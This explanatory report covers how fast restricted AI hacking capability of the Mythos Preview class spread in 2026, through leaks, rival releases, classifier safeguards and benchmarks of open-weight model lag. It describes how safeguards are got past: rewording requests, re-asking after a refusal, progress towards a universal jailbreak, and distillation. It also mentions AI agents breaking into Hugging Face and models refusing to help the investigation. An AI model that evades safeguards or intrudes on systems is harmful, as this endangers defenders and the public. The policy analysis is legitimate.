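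Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before it was announced, so their head start had already begun, and they put it to use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tracked the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Those figures count flaws found, some of which may not have been patched yet.

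### How far ahead the model was

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into a single index and fitted a straight line to AI models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line would reach seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, was three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

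Ordinary progress along that line would have produced a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026 and one like GPT-5.5 in late July. GPT-5.5 came out about sixteen days after Mythos Preview was announced, but it was about three and a half months of ordinary progress behind. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller. The estimate is also a poor guide to when a particular rival would catch up, because any rival might jump ahead of the trend as Anthropic had.

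Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding flaws. Its index mostly measures exploit writing, and the best models were already close to the maximum score on every good public test of flaw-finding it knew of. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities coincided with a surge in spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview also found only one minor vulnerability, and raised four false alarms, in curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

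Other partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws. It said the newer model's practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were serious.

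If models already on sale could find many of the same flaws, attackers had part of the capability before the partners did. The partners' real head start was in quickly proving which flaws an attacker could exploit, which let them decide what to repair first.

### Unauthorised access from the first day

A leak can end a head start whatever rivals do, and outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, after a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model for two weeks. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, they belonged to a Discord group that looks for information about unreleased models, and they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for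 others. Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos through one of its vendors' systems. The group that gained access had not been using the model for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

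If these people had been attackers, the head start against them would have ended the day the public learned of the model. They seem to have been enthusiasts, and they had reached only a running copy of the model. Anthropic could cut off their access, whereas a thief who copied the weights could have kept using them indefinitely. The incident therefore did not give attackers in general an equivalent model.

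The unauthorized access raised doubts about who else had got in. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had failed where a Discord group succeeded. The question is fair, but it is not evidence that they got in. The Discord group's access became known because somebody talked to a reporter, which a spy would not do, so the lack of other reports is only weakly reassuring. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, noted that by 29 April Anthropic had neither named the vendor nor explained exactly what went wrong. The head start may have been far shorter against a few capable governments than against ordinary criminals.

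### OpenAI's models from April to July

The best-known comparisons between Mythos Preview and its rivals come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed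 against a well-defended company.

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would offer it only to a small set of companies through Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders. Later that month OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted for defensive work. Neowin contrasted Anthropic, which had admitted a select few organisations, with OpenAI, which was opening its security model to thousands of developers.

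OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5 on about 23 April and made it available to anyone. If this was the model Axios had heard about, the release was far wider than its report had predicted. The public version had strict safeguards, and only vetted defenders could get a version with fewer. On 30 April AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Two weeks later Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, called the two models comparable and stressed that OpenAI's was generally available.

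Both compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later received a newer version, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, against an updated 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, the partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, so the early comparisons made OpenAI look closer than it was.

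With only ten attempts per model, though, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about one comparison in four if the two models were equally good. AISI's shorter tasks could not separate them either, because both models solved nearly all of the longest ones. The "Cooling Tower" result and Epoch's wider tests make it likely that Mythos Preview was ahead, especially at writing exploits. But GPT-5.5 was close enough to undermine Graham's estimate that the nearest rival was at least six months away.

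On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes it as the least restricted model in OpenAI's security range. It is hard to compare separately with Mythos Preview because The Decoder labels the OpenAI model on AISI's chart for "The Last Ones" as GPT-5.5-Cyber, while AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a variant of GPT-5.5, so the main difference for an attacker was probably which requests each model would accept.

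At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6, giving its strongest version, Sol, to a small group of trusted organisations on 26 June. The broad release followed on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol's hacking ability "High", one level below the top of the company's scale. Sol could find vulnerabilities and write pieces of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. This does not show that Sol was weaker than Mythos Preview, whose successes at AISI came against networks with no active defence.

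### One model in two forms

Anthropic had by then released its own public model of this class. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. It did only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests.

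Fable 5's safeguards depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model already on sale, and notifies the user. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and conceded that they would catch some harmless requests, but more than 95% of sessions never triggered them. Another classifier screens for attempts at distillation, because Anthropic feared that a competitor might copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without adequate safeguards. The company also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Access to both models lapsed after a US government order in June, and Anthropic later restored it.

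| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Roughly fifty chosen organisations | Finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts (early version: 3 of 10) |
| About 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with strict safeguards | Finished it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, with fewer restrictions | A variant of GPT-5.5 |
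| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with hacking requests sent to Opus 4.8 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Modestly better than Mythos Preview |
| 26 June, then 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trusted organisations, then the public with tighter safeguards than before | No complete attacks on hardened targets in OpenAI's tests |

### Why Anthropic released when it did

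Anthropic attributed the timing to improved safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". This fits the 7 April plan, which made wider access depend on safeguards. Anthropic also had supporting test results. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request.

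Even so, Anthropic took less than three months to go from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. It had commercial reasons to hurry. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for about 47 days, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Anthropic did not mention OpenAI in its public explanation, but said its priority had been to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. A company under no pressure could have spent the summer making the classifiers more precise.

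Both explanations are probably right. Competition, or the wish to sell its best model, gave Anthropic a reason to release early, and the classifiers let it do so without offering the public the abilities it had withheld in April. OpenAI likewise opened DALL-E 2 fully soon after Stable Diffusion appeared. Nobody can say how many weeks the rivalry took off the delay without knowing what Anthropic would have done if GPT-5.5 had never existed.

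There is less evidence that the rivalry weakened safeguards. Anthropic blocked a whole subject area instead of trying to block only malicious requests, and one of its outside testers found Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards the most robust of any model it had examined. OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. In these few months, the two companies released models sooner than Anthropic had expected, but with tighter controls on hacking.

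### Whether a guarded release ends the head start

If GPT-5.5 counts as an equivalent model that attackers could use, the head start lasted sixteen days from Anthropic's announcement, plus the few weeks before it when partners already had Mythos Preview. If models released with safeguards do not count, the head start was still running when Sol went on general sale in July. Which models count also determines whether Anthropic achieved anything after April by continuing to refuse to offer the unguarded model to everyone.

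AISI takes the second view, describing the defenders' preparation time as lasting until today's best hacking abilities might become available *without the same safeguards*. Axios also warned that the head start was vanishing, but noted that neither company offered the full capability to everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) drew the same distinction in its headline. On this view, Fable 5 is not an equivalent model, because equivalence depends on hacking tasks, and in Anthropic's tests the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on them.

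Those tests did not include attempts to get round the safeguards, but real attackers would try. Anthropic expects them to be highly motivated and thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test of Fable 5. The hacker in Addis Ababa had got past the safeguards of older models just by rewording his requests. An attacker may need a model's full ability only long enough to write one good exploit.

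Opus 4.8 still answers the high-risk requests that Fable 5 diverts to it. Axios's report that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them seems too strong. In scores Epoch AI collected from a test of complete, multi-stage attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, a little more than half as often as Mythos Preview (29.2%), which Anthropic withheld in April. Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time. But attackers could already pay to use Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's release gave nothing new to those who failed to beat its classifiers.

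A public release with safeguards can also shorten the head start by helping a developer with no safeguards catch up. Anthropic's classifier against distillation is meant to reduce this risk, but the company has not shown how much copying it prevents.

Sceptics of the fuss over Mythos Preview also argued that the danger must have been exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and its release did not cause a catastrophe. Epoch replied that GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at writing exploits. GPT-5.5's safeguards may also have worked, or attackers may have needed more than a few weeks to make use of the model. The lack of a catastrophe fits all of these explanations, but it counts against the idea that releasing a model with safeguards immediately gives every attacker the capabilities the partners had.

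A guarded release probably cuts short defenders' head start over experts willing to spend weeks on jailbreaks and lose many accounts, but preserves much of it over most other criminals. The developer can prolong that protection by watching for new jailbreak methods and blocking them. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed only to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that the company could catch the method before people used it at scale.

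Vetted access carries its own risks, because any employee, contractor or supplier of an approved organisation could let somebody else in, as the Discord group had already shown. By October 2026 Anthropic had opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals could apply. Wider access lets defenders whom Project Glasswing had left out begin their head start, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

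OpenAI argued for giving ordinary defenders wide access even to a public model. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow as models improved. If that is right, a public release with safeguards can help many defenders before it helps many attackers. A hospital that could never have joined Anthropic's programme gets its first useful access on the day of the public release, and its head start lasts until the safeguards fail or somebody releases an equivalent model without them.

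## How far open-weight models trail on hacking tests

Attackers are most likely to get an unguarded equivalent of Mythos Preview as an open-weight model. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how long a defensive head start can last, even if every closed developer guards its models perfectly. In 2026, most estimates of this lag on hacking tests fell between four and seven months.

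### Measuring a lag in months

Testers measure the lag by giving the same tasks to a new open-weight model and to older closed ones, finding the closed model whose results it matches, and counting the months between the two release dates. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Its lag is four months if it matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, but nearly seven if it matches only Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

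Testers can usually compare only released models. A developer may use a stronger model internally for months before selling it, so open-weight models trail the best model in existence by more than the published lag. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so testers have to measure any lag behind it from its announcement on 7 April, although partners had been using it for several weeks by then. A lag behind Mythos Preview also differs from one behind Opus 4.6, because anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6, with its safeguards, while open-weight developers were catching up, but only chosen organisations were supposed to have Mythos Preview.

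The choice of tests matters at least as much. When the best models all score near the maximum, a follower seems to have caught up even if it would fall behind on harder tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all models on one fixed set of tests, since every test reflects the period in which it was made. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities in a test called CyberGym but trailed both at writing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI had already suspected in June that CyberGym scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

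Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of general ability, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests that anyone can download. But the gap measured on private tests may be too high, because private testers often rely on outside companies to run the open models, and these companies may run them badly.

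A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get good results from it. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study by Lyptus Research, gives an example. The study measured the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model fails half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, this was 3.1 hours. When Lyptus reran the tasks the model had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the figure rose to 10.5 hours. The study estimated that this measure was doubling every 5.7 months, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than the entire lag of open-weight models. Some of the gain may have come from giving the model a second try.

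### The AI Security Institute's study

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail on hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 needed some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight were meant for people with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

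At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best hacking models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. To check whether its token limit had distorted the result, AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and each model still matched the same older models.

AISI then ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with 32 steps, allowing 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even at release.

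The longer lag on the simulated network could mean that open-weight developers copy single skills sooner than they learn to combine them in a long attack. But AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. If the model had lost track, better supporting software might help it continue, and an attacker could write that software after downloading the model.

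Together the two results give AISI's range of four to seven months. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI warned that the new figure does not predict whether or when open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, since GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps. It also thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had done no tuning to improve their performance.

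The open models were also cheaper:

| | Full run on "The Last Ones" | Per narrow task that both models of a pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one run with either Opus model. Repeated runs help most on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds by luck, and much less where it gets stuck at the same step every time. Safeguards barely hindered the tests, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got past the refusals just by asking again.

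### CAISI on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model trailed by four months in hacking, where its ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, and by six months overall, where its ability was similar to GPT-5.2's.

CAISI did not match models on a single test. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is from the pattern of successes and failures. This lets it compare models that have not all taken the same tests. In its simplest form, if *a* is a model's ability, *d* a task's difficulty and *p* the chance that the model solves the task, then

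log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (*a* − *d*) / 400.

A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving any task by ten. If it used to solve half the tasks at a given difficulty, it would now solve about 91% of them.

The individual scores show how far GLM-5.2 still trailed. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with marks for each of 16 stages on the way to a full exploit. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles.

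| | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was not far behind Opus 4.8 on the puzzles, but it scored little more than half as much on exploits. ExploitBench is a better measure than the puzzles of how close GLM-5.2 was to Mythos Preview, because exploit writing was the ability that had most worried Anthropic.

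CAISI's software tests support the suspicion about public benchmarks. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 percentage points on a public set of programming problems and by 38 on a private set that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on the private set. Both hacking tests in the table are public, so CAISI's four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

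CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. This is the right comparison for a head start, which depends on the full ability a developer is withholding. It would overstate what criminals could buy, because the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 block some of the same work. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks, and its users can remove the refusals anyway.

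A month after GLM-5.2, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In one of ten attempts it took over the whole network, which no model had done before Mythos Preview.

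Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test two weeks earlier, so differences in set-up alone can change a score by a few points. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The two institutes did not say how many months Kimi K3 lags, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. A rough guess from AISI's earlier results is five months, since Opus 4.6 came out five months before Kimi K3 and averaged 16 steps on "The Last Ones", about the same as Kimi K3.

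### Epoch AI's estimate and whether the lag is shrinking

In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry measured the lag again in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on the index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

This gap is longer than the four months CAISI found, although GLM-5.3 is newer and stronger than GLM-5.2. Part of the reason is probably that GLM-5.3 had to catch up with leading models that had just improved unusually sharply, while GLM-5.2 only had to match models from before April. Epoch AI's index also gives weight to newer exploit-writing tests, on which open-weight models do worse than on AISI's narrow tasks.

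People also count back from different dates. Subtracting release dates measures the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. If nobody releases a better one for two months while closed models keep improving, the lag grows by two months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe "today's" best open-weight model as equal to the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Counting back from their October newsletter gives March or April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The same lag therefore implies that an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview if it is counted from October, but not if it is counted from August.

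| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks and networks | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The evidence that the lag is shrinking comes mainly from AISI, which compared its own results over time. Other figures show no clear trend. *Import AI 452*, Clark's newsletter, reports that the Lyptus study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. All of these numbers are consistent with a lag that fell somewhat after 2025 and has since stayed at around half a year, but also with no change at all, because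 the measured lag depends so much on the choice of tests.

The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months shrinks. IAPS cites a UK government assessment that AI hacking capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the old pace, a follower eight months behind had half the leader's ability. At the new pace, a follower five and a half months behind has less than two fifths of it. Defenders who always have the leading model would then be further ahead of attackers than before, but each capability would still reach attackers sooner.

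### Booz Allen's index of attacking models

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor that sells security services to governments and companies, asked how long the rest of the field would take to match the leader. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 American and Chinese models by the average of two scores out of 100. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing their source code. The other measures how far it gets in breaking into a live, defended company network, with and without a stolen password. The firm scored the break-ins from the network's logs rather than the models' reports.

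Claude Mythos scored 80 and the runner-up, Grok 4.5, scored 49. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came fifth and sixth, with 38 and 37, just ahead of Opus 4.8 with 36. CAISI's tests had put GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.8, so even the order of the models depends on the test. Given a stolen password, Mythos took full control of the network in every attempt, and it was the only model to do so from outside without one. But three other models reached full control at least once, including GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download.

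The flaw-finding test again shows that an easy task can hide a gap between models. Booz Allen planted a vulnerability in a small program, and American and Chinese models alike scored close to the maximum. It then tried a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library. Only Anthropic's leading models spotted it, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. But the same passage says nine leading models scored zero on this flaw, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm never reconciles the two statements.

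Booz Allen forecast that within six months most models would be able to carry out a complete attack, as Mythos could. It did not explain how it reached this figure, and it has a commercial interest in a short forecast because it launched the report on 2 September together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against AI attackers. The tests are more credible than the forecast because they rest on logged results, though nobody outside the firm appears to have repeated them.

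Early results give the forecast mixed support. By 28 October Booz Allen had tested 30 models, and three had reached what it called autonomous frontier capability. That is far short of most, although the list includes small and old models that will never improve. Open-weight models had improved faster than this count shows. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, scored 70 for breaking into the network, up from 47 for GLM-5.2. The best American score was 86. American models kept a clear lead in finding flaws.

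Booz Allen found that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos when given an attack harness, supporting software that helps a model carry out attacks. This may be the firm's most important finding for a head start. Its rankings come from models working without a harness, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth of the 18. Booz Allen gave no score for the Sonnet model with the harness, so it is hard to know how close it came to Mythos. The result is at least consistent with Schneier's account of the company in Prague that reproduced some of Anthropic's results with a smaller model.

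The firm did not test open-weight models with harnesses built to suit them. If a harness helps GLM-5.2 as much as one helped Sonnet, then since June skilled attackers may have had close to Mythos's ability to break into networks. A harness is less likely to close the gap in finding subtle flaws, which requires understanding the code. The published lags compare models in similar set-ups, so they are better estimates for attackers who use a model as released than for those who can engineer ways to compensate for its weaknesses.

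### What the lag implies for a head start

Suppose an open-weight model matches the leader's model *L* months after the leader announces or releases it on date *A*, and that defenders got access on date *D*. The head start then satisfies

*H* ≤ *L* + (*A* − *D*).

For Mythos Preview, *A* − *D* was several weeks. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, counting from 7 April 2026, the head start would end between early August and early November, however long Anthropic and OpenAI held back. A leak, a good jailbreak or a closed rival with weak safeguards could end it sooner.

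The measured lags may be a poor guide to *L* for a model like Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI put about seven months ahead of the trend. At their usual pace, open-weight developers would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it (their usual four to seven, plus those seven), and so would have caught up between March and June 2027. Past lags also describe models that were on sale for rivals to copy, so withholding a model may lengthen the lag.

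The extra time turned out to be short or nonexistent. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, less than six months after its announcement. If they are right, open-weight developers caught up on most of the jump as well as their usual lag.

Governments may be able to lengthen *L*, for instance by restricting chips, but a leading developer acting alone mostly cannot. The developer can gain time more reliably by giving defenders access earlier. Two more months of early access would extend the limit from six months to eight.

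## GLM-5.3: an open-weight release delayed by two weeks

GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model that Anthropic judged comparable to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, because it thought the model was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws to need more safety work first. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

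### The announcement and the delay

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. All its gains came from post-training, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its public description of the model, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded this training. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, since Axios reports that it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Z.ai had not planned for the model's skill at writing exploits.

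Z.ai had more than doubled its score for exploit writing in about two months, without training a new base model. GLM-5.2's weights were already public under a licence that let anyone modify them, so another skilled team could have tried the same thing even if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3.

Researchers from two Chinese universities and several security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, had already tried the model on real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* reports that they confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Axios credits a similar total to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so earlier versions may have found some of these vulnerabilities.

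During the two weeks, selected security partners were to test the model in controlled settings while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no such control over downloaded copies.

The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with the main model's 753 billion. Z.ai published Flash's weights before it released the main model's. Booz Allen later scored Flash far above GLM-5.2 at breaking into a network, which means attackers could download part of the new capability before the two weeks were over.

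### Z.ai's case for publishing

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders whom Anthropic had left out. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers needed advanced tools, and that a few sellers of closed models should not control who got them. It wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and launched OpenVuln, a scanning service that uses GLM-5.3. Engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel had tried the model as a bug scanner. Guillermo Rauch, who runs Vercel, expected the model's low price to make it a boon for defensive work, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

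This argument has some merit, since Project Glasswing reached only a small fraction of the defenders who Anthropic thought would need such tools. Defenders also can't always rely on closed models when they most need help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

But Z.ai could have provided most of this help without publishing the weights. It could have scanned code for open-source maintainers and sold small teams cheap access from its own servers, while cutting off anyone who abused it. A team that downloads the model can keep its code private and avoid a provider's refusals, which matters if it handles secret code or is under attack, but criminals gain the same advantages. A small team that first got GLM-5.3 on 28 August got it on the same day as attackers, so it had no head start.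 Z.ai probably had a commercial motive too, since GLM-5.2 had won it a following among developers abroad.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the leading models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Besides CyberGym and ExploitBench, Z.ai used ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, and counted how many each model completed in six hours.

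| | CyberGym (finding flaws) | ExploitBench (writing exploits) | ExploitGym tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |

Z.ai labels the last set of scores as Fable 5's, while Baptista and Chen of Reuters attribute them to Mythos 5. They are almost certainly right about the exploit tests, because Fable 5 passes exploit requests to Opus 4.8, which scored far lower.

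Anthropic, not Z.ai, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which is weaker than Mythos 5. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good and each attempt were independent, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

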